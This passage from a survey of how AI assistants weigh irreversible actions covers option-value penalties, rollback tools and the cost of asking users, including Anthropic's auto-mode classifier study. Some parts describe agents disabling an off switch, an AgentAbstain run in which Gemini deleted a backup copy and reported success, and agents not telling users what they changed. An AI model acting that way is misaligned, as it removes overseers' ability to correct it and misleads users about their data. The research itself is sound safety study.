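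As p approaches 0, R′ approaches the average reward and the discount factor returns to γ. An assistant that will never learn the goal can do no better than maximize the average reward, so it gains nothing from keeping extra options open. This matches Graham-Tomasi's result that the prospect of learning matters only if one can learn.

As p approaches 1, preserving options adds nothing, because the assistant learns the truth before anything it does in ignorance can matter. Although the formula may seem to put all the weight on options in this limit, the discount factor falls to 0, so the states that the assistant's actions lead to no longer count. Options are valuable at intermediate values of p, when the assistant must act now and will learn more later.

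Asking a question is a way to raise p, the probability of learning everything that matters. An assistant would have little need to preserve options if it could ask easily and one truthful answer revealed the whole goal, but an answer about the archive may reveal nothing about the forgotten report. An assistant that treats that answer as complete acts as though p were 1, and may throw away options it still needs.

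Turner and colleagues also rewrite their result as the average reward minus a penalty for lost attainable value, weighted by p/(1 − p). The weight should therefore be greater when a correction is likely to come soon. It is about 0.11 if p is 10 per cent, and 1 if p is 50 per cent. However, they have not shown that AUP solves their game, and AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as the losses their formula counts.

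The experiments compared an AUP agent with an agent that pursued only the stated reward, in the crate and person gridworlds. After ten steps, the true goal replaced the stated one. Each agent's score combined the reward it earned in the first ten steps, measured by the true goal, with the most it could still earn afterwards.

| True goal | AUP agent's lead, crate | AUP agent's lead, person |
|---|---|---|
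| 1,000 random goals, average | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of random goals on which it led | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The reverse of that goal | −2 | −20 |

The results look like those of an insurance policy. In the person gridworld, the AUP agent did slightly worse than its rival on the typical random goal, but occasional large gains brought the average above zero. It gained hundreds of points when the side effect was harmful and lost at most 20 when the designers wanted the side effect. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two gridworlds gave such different results for random goals. The experiments fixed the time of the reveal and tested the older AUP penalty instead of the policy from the theorem, so they show that the score is a reasonable way to measure side effects but don't test the formula.

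### Pausing at the irreversible step

A penalty inside the reward function counts against every plan that contains an irreversible step. An assistant asked to reorganise a server might never begin because the plan ends with deleting the old copies. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose that the agent should start on such plans but pause when a particular action would destroy option value, and then seek more information about what the person wants. They measure the effect of an action by

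Impact(s, a) = E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

where the average is over the reward functions r that the agent considers possible. Only losses count. The agent plans without the penalty and applies it only when choosing its next action, taking the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a)

For the archive in the original example, the impact of deletion is 0.1 × 200 = 20, which equals the hurdle in option-value theory for deleting today instead of tomorrow. In the 2 per cent case, the impact is 4. With λ at 1, deletion scores 5.8 − 4 = 1.8. Doing nothing today scores about 5.7, because the assistant plans as though it will delete the archive tomorrow. It therefore waits, and without new information it repeats the same calculation every day and never deletes the archive. A truthful answer from the user ends the waiting and raises the expected value to 8.8, after subtracting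 1 for asking. If the user doesn't want the archive, the impact of deleting it falls to zero and the assistant goes ahead.

In this case the impact and the value of the information are both 4. The pause rule therefore stops the assistant at the same point as the rule for choosing questions, provided both use the same probabilities. The pause rule adds protection only if the assistant's distribution includes goals it wouldn't otherwise have considered. If every reward function in the distribution treats the archive as worthless, the impact of deleting it is zero. Random auxiliary goals can avoid this problem, but they also give the assistant reasons to protect things nobody wants.

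Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own experiments show this trade-off. In a gridworld kitchen, the agent can turn flour into dough and then turn the dough into cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. It can't reverse any of these steps. Two sources of evidence conflict: a person called Alice says she wants toast, for example, but usually eats cake. The agent should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. The researchers compared seven ways of combining the two sources, with five runs of each:

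- Adding the two reward functions together left no uncertainty, so the agent never paused and made toast, which had the higher reward.
- Their new method, which gives weight to behaviour between what the two sources recommend, was among the most reliable at making dough and stopping. Sometimes it did nothing at all.
- When both sources also gave pasta a small reward, methods with a broad distribution kept the flour. The new method made dough, which ruled out pasta.
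- When both sources favoured cake, the method with the broadest distribution refused to bake one, because it gave some probability to cake being bad.

In the experiments, the agents paused but never asked Alice a question or received new information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied learning and option preservation separately because, they said, existing algorithms that combined learning and acting required a lot of computation and worked only where option value was not a concern. The results show that an agent can stop at the right step in a toy kitchen, but the experiments did not test whether it would then ask a useful question and act well on the answer.

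### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Reversible changes* (2019) that reversibility can't be measured without knowing what people value. He imagines a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. On the way, the robot would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, the kick can't be undone.

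Armstrong argues that almost every action is irreversible in some detail, and that people call an action reversible when they can return to a state that is similar enough for their purposes. The same physical event can therefore be reversible for one purpose and irreversible for another. Nearly any action would be a disaster by the standard of some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing.

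The archive example has the same problem. The relative reachability formula assigns a penalty of 0.63 to permanently deleting an empty temporary file, the same as for deleting the archive. A β high enough to stop the assistant from deleting the archive would also stop it from deleting the temporary file.

In the comments on the post, Turner replied that AUP has little to do with literal reversibility. Its purpose, he said, is to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and leaving the bucket alone carries no real risk. Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that only human preferences distinguish those situations from the rest. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that a penalty based on many goals would reflect the cost of replacement. Few goals depend on particular molecules, so kicking over an expensive salt mixture would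 make more goals harder to achieve, and by a larger margin, than kicking over a cheap one. This deals with the factory's water but not the widow's, which she values for reasons unrelated to its usefulness for other goals.

Krakovna accepted that a measure with no information about values can't recognise sentimental worth. But the designer can lower the weight of the whole penalty for an urgent task, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool. The designer can also give some states or goals more weight than others, and may be able to infer those weights from how people have arranged their surroundings. In her view, an impact measure can depend on values, provided it requires less information about them than learning everything a person wants. Armstrong agreed, arguing that such methods need some human preferences but not all, since people with very different values can agree on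 what counts as a small impact.

This concession weakens the case for reversibility as an alternative to asking, but doesn't defeat it. An assistant can protect an archive without knowing who wants it or why if it has a rule that business records matter and temporary files don't. Someone still has to supply that rule, and it won't protect a temporary file that holds the only copy of a letter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, suggests learning the range of likely tasks from human feedback. The person would then answer general questions in advance instead of one about each file.

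*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) notes that a penalty on all change may also discourage side effects that people would welcome. It adds that people's tolerance for side effects varies. If keeping a box off a rug would make a delivery take ten times as long, the owner may prefer a dirty rug.

Recent safety tools for agents built on language models build judgements about reversibility into their scores. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) counts an action as reversible if the software offers an operation that restores the previous state, so writing a draft that the user can later discard qualifies, but deleting a file from a store with no version history doesn't. *Ajar* (2026) sorts agents' actions into weighted harm tiers by whether someone can undo them and how far their effects reach. *POLAR* (2026) grades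 how well one operation can make up for another. An exact inverse receives its full annotated weight w, while an operation that only compensates receives w × (1 − the weight of what remains lost). If w is 1 and someone judges that a refund leaves a customer with a loss weighted at 0.3, the original charge scores 0.7, but if they judge the loss to be 0.8, it scores 0.2.

The overall weight of the penalty is also a matter of judgement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight automatically, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. This keeps the average rate of harm near a chosen target but offers little protection against a single irreversible loss.

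### Whose options does the agent preserve?

The formulas for reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what the person can still do. Suppose the assistant moves the archive into an encrypted store and only the assistant has the key. It can still bring the archive back, so its options hardly change, but the user has lost access.

The same gap affects shutdown. An agent has to keep running to achieve almost any goal, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so being switched off looks like a huge loss of options. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own ability to pursue goals may stop people from correcting it. Their model rules this out by assuming that the assistant's actions don't affect the time of the reveal, but a real assistant could influence whether and when its user corrects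 it.

AUP uses absolute values, which is meant to make it penalise gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch is a large gain, which a measure that counts only losses would ignore. In the 2019 tests, the full version left the switch alone, while the version that counted only decreases disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split when they compared the agent's actions with a history in which it had never acted. They also noted that penalising gains can hold the agent back from useful change. For example, freeing disk space makes many other goals easier, so an assistant would be penalised for doing it even when that is its job.

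Even the full version works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal earns 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. That goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now, and 249 if it does nothing for one step and then disables the switch. An agent that compares only these two choices faces a penalty of 1, and in the tests it disabled the switch. The successful version compared disabling the switch with continued inaction, which ends in shutdown, so its penalty was far larger.

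The pause rule counts only losses, so it has the weakness that the full version of AUP was designed to remove. Disabling an off switch doesn't reduce the agent's ability to pursue any goal, so the rule counts its impact as zero and gives the agent no reason to pause. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test a case with an off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the goal itself instead. It proves that, for a class of goals that place no value on their own survival, designers can construct a version that accepts updates. An agent with the modified goal would have no reason to protect its options against the people correcting it, but it would still need another safeguard for the archive.

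## Trying a reversible version first, or waiting

Before taking an irreversible step, an assistant can learn more without asking a direct question. It can try a reversible version of the action first, which helps show whether people want the full action, or it can wait for more information to arrive.

### Forms of trial

The mildest trial is a simulation, in which the agent predicts what an action would do without changing anything. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that predicts the page that would follow a click on "Purchase" and revises its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that carry out blockchain transactions, requires simulation because nobody can reverse them. The software simulates each transaction the agent proposes. If the result is unsafe, the agent returns to planning. If it looks safe,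 a second check screens the transaction, and the user sees a readable preview of its effects and cost before signing.

A forecast can be wrong, and an agent can ignore it, so adding forecasts does not guarantee safer behaviour. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) distinguishes agents that choose when to consult a forecast from agents whose actions a guard intercepts and checks.

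A dry run checks the real command without carrying it out. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. The checker tested whether each command was well formed, whether the program existed and whether its options were valid. It caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands, with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. But it would pass a correctly written command to delete the archive, because it doesn't check whether the user wants the command carried out.

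When an agent prepares a draft for review, it does all the work except the last step. For example, it writes an email, and the user decides whether to send it. Reviewing the draft still takes the user's attention, but the user can react to the actual email instead of imagining it.

Instead of deleting the archive immediately, the assistant can quarantine it by moving it, recording its new location and setting a deletion date. If anyone objects before that date, the assistant restores the archive; otherwise, it deletes it. The assistant's other actions must not be able to affect the quarantined copy. *AgentAbstain* (2026) records a run in which Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction to copy a file into an archive folder and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. It also deleted the new archive copy and reported success.

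In a staged release, the agent applies the full action to a few cases before the rest. An assistant that has to change the settings on 1,000 accounts might start with 10. If the change breaks one account in 20, a random batch of 10 has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one broken account, and a batch of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. The change still fully affects the people in the first batch, so a staged release limits the harm but doesn't necessarily make it reversible.

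The last form is a checkpoint with rollback. Software saves the state of the system, the agent acts for real, and a person or program examines the outcome. If it is bad, the software restores the saved state.

### Thirty days without the archive

Suppose the assistant hides the archive for 30 days and deletes it if nobody complains. If the user doesn't want the archive, the delay costs 1.5. If the user does want it, there is a 0.8 probability that they notice in time, and the disruption costs 3. Otherwise the assistant deletes it and the loss is 200. The expected value is

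0.9 × (10 − 1.5) + 0.1 × (0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−200)) = 7.65 − 4.24 = 3.41

The trial is better than keeping the archive, but it is worth less than half of the 8 that a truthful answer yields. Most of the shortfall comes from the 2 per cent of cases where the user wants the archive and doesn't notice that it is gone. If the user always noticed, the trial would be worth 7.35.

A trial is informative only if it provokes the same reaction as the full action would. Hiding the archive can make the monthly report fail in front of the user, which a simulated deletion can't, so it can reveal a need that the user forgot to mention. In the earlier example, users forgot in a fifth of the cases in which they wanted the archive, and asking alone was worth only 4. If the assistant asks and then hides the archive for 30 days, and every such lapse comes to light in that time, the combination is worth 6.59.

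People must also react before the trial ends. Computer departments have long used a version of this trial, known as a scream test. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes switching off relatively inactive servers, often without knowing who owned them, and waiting for complaints. About 15 per cent of all machines turned out to be unused, but people needed some others for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year. A system administrator writing for Red Hat describes a 30-day process that includes unplugging a machine from the network for two weeks. If a machine is needed on only one day a year, a two-week test that starts on a random date has about a 4 per cent chance of including that day.

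Silence for 30 days is stronger evidence that the archive is unwanted if a user who wanted it would probably have noticed it was gone. If the chance of noticing is 80 per cent, silence lowers the probability that the user wants the archive from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent, low enough to justify deletion. If the chance is 50 per cent, the probability falls only to 5.3 per cent, and the assistant should still keep the archive. The trial is worth starting only if the chance of noticing is above about 63 per cent. Many IT managers seem to regard silence as weak evidence. In a survey reported in Energy Star's *identify and remove unused servers*, only 9 per cent relied on a lack of complaints after switching a server off, and 1 per cent on a lack of complaints after an unplanned outage.

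A longer trial catches more mistakes but loses more value if the archive is unwanted. Suppose each further 30 days reveals four fifths of the needs that are still hidden, and loses another 1.5 if the archive is unwanted. A 60-day trial is then worth 5.21 and a 90-day trial 4.49, so the assistant should stop at about two months. If the remaining needs are all for tax records that nobody will open for years, the second month reveals nothing and the value of the 60-day trial falls to 2.06.

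The assistant can also make people more likely to notice a mistake by telling them what it has done. If a note in the empty folder raised the chance of noticing from 0.8 to 0.95, the 30-day trial would be worth about 6.4. Current agents often don't tell users what they have done. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools showed them only part of the relevant evidence. In one condition, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one made four agents 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act. In another, 12 agents took the reversible action, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs where they took it. Making an action reversible can therefore lead to more mistakes, and agents often don't send the message that would help users catch them.

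### Waiting for the answer to turn up

Suppose instead that the assistant leaves the archive alone for a week, and that this delay lowers the value of the outcome by 2. There is a 50% chance that the user will mention, unprompted, whether anyone needs the archive. If the user says nothing, the assistant keeps it. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5.

| Method | Archive unwanted (0.9) | Archive wanted (0.1) | Expected value |
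|---|---|---|---|
| Keep without learning anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a week | +3 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Hide for 30 days, then delete | +8.5 | −42.4 | 3.41 |
| Ask and get a truthful answer | +9 | −1 | 8 |

The trial has a higher average value than waiting, but it can lose an archive someone wants. Waiting avoids that risk in this example because the assistant deletes the archive only after hearing that nobody needs it.

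Like Bernanke's firms, an agent should wait when what it expects to learn is worth more than what it loses by the delay. For the archive, waiting a week is worthwhile if the chance of hearing the answer is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. In the earlier case, where the chance that the user wants the archive was 2 per cent, learning the truth is worth only 4. An even chance of hearing it is therefore worth 2, which only equals the loss from waiting, so the assistant might as well delete the archive at once.

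If the assistant hears nothing in the first week, it faces the same choice again. If the chance of hearing in the second week is still one half, a plan to wait up to two weeks is worth 3.75. But a week of silence may suggest that the user won't raise the subject. Once the chance of hearing in the next week falls below 22 per cent, the assistant should stop waiting and either ask or keep the archive.

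Delay helps only if the later decision will be better informed, or if the action itself will become more beneficial or less harmful. People often argue for delay because a step is irreversible and they can always take it later. But the step may be less final than it looks, since some effects fade on their own, and the chance to take it may pass.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a full disk stops the night's backup. Sometimes the assistant can keep both choices open by taking a reversible action. If a hotel is filling up, for example, the assistant can book a room with free cancellation. It must still find out before the cancellation period ends whether the user wants the trip.

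### Tests of rollback

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on long engineering tasks. At each decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the model's context (the text it is working from) and the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores both the context and the files, and adds the note.

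On 82 tasks with GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the full system with an agent that could only carry on from where it was, and with versions of the system that lacked one part:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files did worse than having no rewind at all, probably because the agent resumed with a description of its surroundings that was no longer true. In another test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck and continued each from the same point, with and without the system. The agent recovered in 30 per cent of cases with the system and 8 per cent without it.

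One task shows how rewinding helps. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue image files, leaving six deliberately faulty ones unchanged. Without rewind, it ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode and overwrote the six files. It later made new faulty files, but their contents differed from the originals and it failed the task. With rewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it, kept its finished repairs and completed the task.

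These results depend on detecting mistakes quickly. After each attempt, the test program told the agent the first requirement it had failed to meet. A user who doesn't notice that the archive is gone gives the agent no such feedback.

Saved states also don't always lead to better work. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave two methods the same budget on difficult programming tasks. Starting over solved 17 of 25, while searching from saved snapshots solved 6. The snapshot method split its budget among several branches and sometimes resumed from a misleading intermediate state. But on a task where the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the source code, restoring full snapshots succeeded in four of five attempts, while restoring only the source code succeeded in none.

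Rollback has to cover everything the action changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if only files are restored, running programs no longer match them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both, and also handles changes to remote databases through compensating actions, which reverse or make up for earlier operations. Before changing a database, the system saves the affected rows. It then makes the change and records which rows to restore or remove. It rejects any request it can't prepare to reverse. Across system and database administration tasks, this added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time. The remote part of the prototype handles only SQL databases and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

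That assumption matters because a rollback can destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit four text files, and another writer then edited each one. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all four cases. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when both edits had changed the same line. *DART* (2026) similarly finds that, in tasks with many steps, saved checkpoints aren't enough when later work depends on the step that has to be undone. A longer trial gives people more time to notice a mistake, but also to do work that depends on it.

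### Effects that rollback cannot cancel

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent message fails the last condition even if the agent can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. Quarantining a private file by uploading it to an outside storage service also fails that condition.

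Even an abandoned trial can disclose information. Some systems save time by running tool calls before they know whether the agent will need them. According to *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026), discarding an unused call doesn't erase what an outside service has recorded about it. A wrong guess can also do direct harm if the call changes something. *SPECMEM* (2026) describes software that guesses the next call from past ones. Allowing only guesses with a similarity score of at least 0.9 still let through 33 to 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The safer rule in its tests relied on each tool's declared label, which showed whether the tool was unsafe to run early, as tools that move money were.

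An attempt to recover from an error can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent renews a subscription and the payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on 12 business tasks, running each with and without it. Without the fault, two small Llama models completed 83.5 per cent of runs. When the fault occurred, they recovered in 46.7 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3 per cent of runs.

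Newer models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.1 per cent of the cases it could otherwise complete, and GLM-5.2 in 21.9 per cent. The most effective remedy was to change the services so that each request carried a key, which let the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. With this protection on all 12 tasks, the two newer models recovered in 97.2 per cent of cases and produced no duplicates. The keys don't help when a service stops halfway through a change. On four tasks with that fault, agents using keys never recovered, while agents that checked the state of the service before retrying recovered in 25.9 per cent of cases.

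When an agent can't restore exactly what it changed, it may still be able to compensate. *POLAR* describes a system called SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a task fails. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that such systems can't help when a tool has no compensating action, as with printing. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that once an agent has taken a step it can only compensate for, better planning can't remove the loss. The remedies are to build tools with better ways to undo their effects, or to leave irreversible steps until later in the task.

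Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the second remedy in *Cordon*. Their system makes the agent's file changes in a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence against a policy before releasing anything. In 45 risky tasks the researchers constructed, an unprotected agent broke the policy every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing the private changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 checks.

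Cordon can't retract a message after releasing it, so its protection depends on the check it makes beforehand. In one case, it blocked a clean-up command because the number of deletions exceeded the policy's limit. Deleting a single archive could fall within that limit, and Cordon would then allow it even if the user wanted to keep the archive.

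## The case for asking rarely: what questions cost

The case for asking rarely is that people will read little of what an agent sends them, including its questions, drafts and previews. Suppose an assistant asks about each of 50 temporary files and then about the archive. The 51 requests look much the same, and by the last one the user may be clicking "yes" without reading. The 50 needless questions have then made the only important one less effective. If attention works like this, an agent that asks less often wastes less of its user's time and protects them better.

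The rule for choosing questions by value of information already subtracts a penalty for each question. But the penalty is usually a fixed amount of the user's time, which leaves out any harm that one question does to later ones.

### What the user pays

The most immediate drawback of asking a question is that it interrupts the user. A question disrupts the user more when they are concentrating than during a pause, so an agent can reduce the disruption by waiting for a pause.

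Questions also cause delay, because the agent's work may stop until the user replies. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative to constant approvals for the company's coding agent. It explained that Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. If an assistant asks about the archive at midnight, it may lose seven hours of work waiting for a reply that takes five seconds to write.

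Replying also takes effort. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 actions in a simulated day spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 200 requests would take 26 minutes. Refusing can take more effort than agreeing because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, agents look for another route after a refusal, which may lead to another request.

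Approval fatigue is people's tendency to give each request less attention as requests repeat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires in this way. The benefit of asking follows an inverted U. It rises with the first requests, then falls once further requests do more harm through lost attention than they prevent. The simulation is only a demonstration, since it used 125 actions by coding agents and artificial personas as reviewers. The paper proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers next.

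Finally, users may switch the questions off. Those who do so to escape trivial requests also lose the question about the archive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

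Some of these users may still be supervising the agent by watching it and interrupting when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work when a long task gradually goes wrong, but it helps little when the agent permanently deletes something in a second.

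### Act, ask or do nothing

A standard way to weigh these costs comes from Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or create an appointment. Let q be the probability that the user has some goal G, such as scheduling a meeting. The program can act (A), do nothing (¬A) or open a dialogue by asking (D), and u gives the utility of each outcome. The expected utilities are:

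- Act: q·u(A, G) + (1 − q)·u(A, ¬G)
- Do nothing: q·u(¬A, G) + (1 − q)·u(¬A, ¬G)
- Ask: q·u(D, G) + (1 − q)·u(D, ¬G)

Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against q, and the program picks the option with the highest value. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it tends to be best when q is in the middle of its range. This gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the first, asks between them, and acts above the second.

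For the archive, G is the user's wish to have it deleted. If the user answers truthfully and the penalty is 1, the thresholds are q = 0.1 and q = 0.995. The assistant should therefore ask when the chance that the user wants to keep the archive is between 0.5 and 90 per cent, the same range as in the assistance game.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is so absorbed in other work that a question costs 4 instead of 1, the assistant should ask only when the chance is between 2 and 60 per cent. At the original 10 per cent, asking is still worth 5, so the assistant should interrupt even a busy user before deleting the archive.

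Horvitz also tried to make interruptions less disruptive. He timed users and found that they took longer to accept help after opening a longer message, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

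His equations deal with one question at a time. They can account for approval fatigue only if the designer lowers the value of asking a user who doesn't want the action. A tired user may approve it anyway, and the loss is then the full harm of the action plus the burden of the question.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code on several plans, it also reported a test of how often people approve actions they should have stopped. In auto mode, a model called a classifier checks actions in place of the user, sorting them into safe and risky. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

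Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

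| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline fits the argument about fatigue, but the comparison is somewhat uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The early rate is a bigger problem for anyone relying on approvals, since testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of requests might prevent the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but something else must explain why the rate started so low.

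Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands that deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

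The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. People whose own files were at risk might read commands more carefully.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing but are also open to question. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

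The planted commands were also visibly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to detect. But a command to delete the archive looks the same whether or not the user wants to keep the archive. A classifier given only the command must either block the deletion in both cases, which is worth 0, or allow it in both, which is worth −11. It can prevent many disasters, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the user's preferences that makes asking valuable.

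### The rate of needless blocks

The 89 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of harmless commands the classifier would also have blocked, since a filter that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not give that figure for the study. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports separate tests. On 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, a fast first check flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A second, more careful check cut that to 0.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of real unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent, in a sample of only 52.

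A rate of 0.4 per cent means about 40 needless blocks in 10,000 actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier will stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones, so roughly five out of six blocks will be needless. The user still faces far fewer interruptions than if they had to approve every action. Anthropic says a needless block usually leads to one retry, because Claude finds another way to proceed.

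In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a request to "free some storage" doesn't necessarily cover deleting the archive. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

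*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an outside stress test of auto mode. According to Yan, automated permission systems missed some overstepping on its benchmark when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

### Independent evidence on approvals

Yan's experiment is the closest independent counterpart to Anthropic's study of human approvals, although it tested a different kind of mistake. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were actions the tasks didn't require, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

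One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Group | Requests per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Approved deleting the timesheet when asked |
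|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 35.3% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 58.6% |

People can do much better than Anthropic's 13.6 per cent. Yan's participants may have done better because their requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount, whereas coding agents often show a technical command. Unreadable requests could explain some of the early failures in Anthropic's test, although the two studies' tasks and participants differed too much to compare the results directly.

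The results also don't support the idea that people answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. The group with a screening model saw eight fewer requests than the first group but blocked a slightly smaller share of overstepping actions. A session of 18 actions may have been too short for fatigue to affect the answers. The scenario was imaginary, and some participants may have been happy for the agent to delete the timesheet, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

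Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for fatigue over months of real work. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. When reviews were ranked by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the lowest tenth to 42.4 per cent in the highest, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

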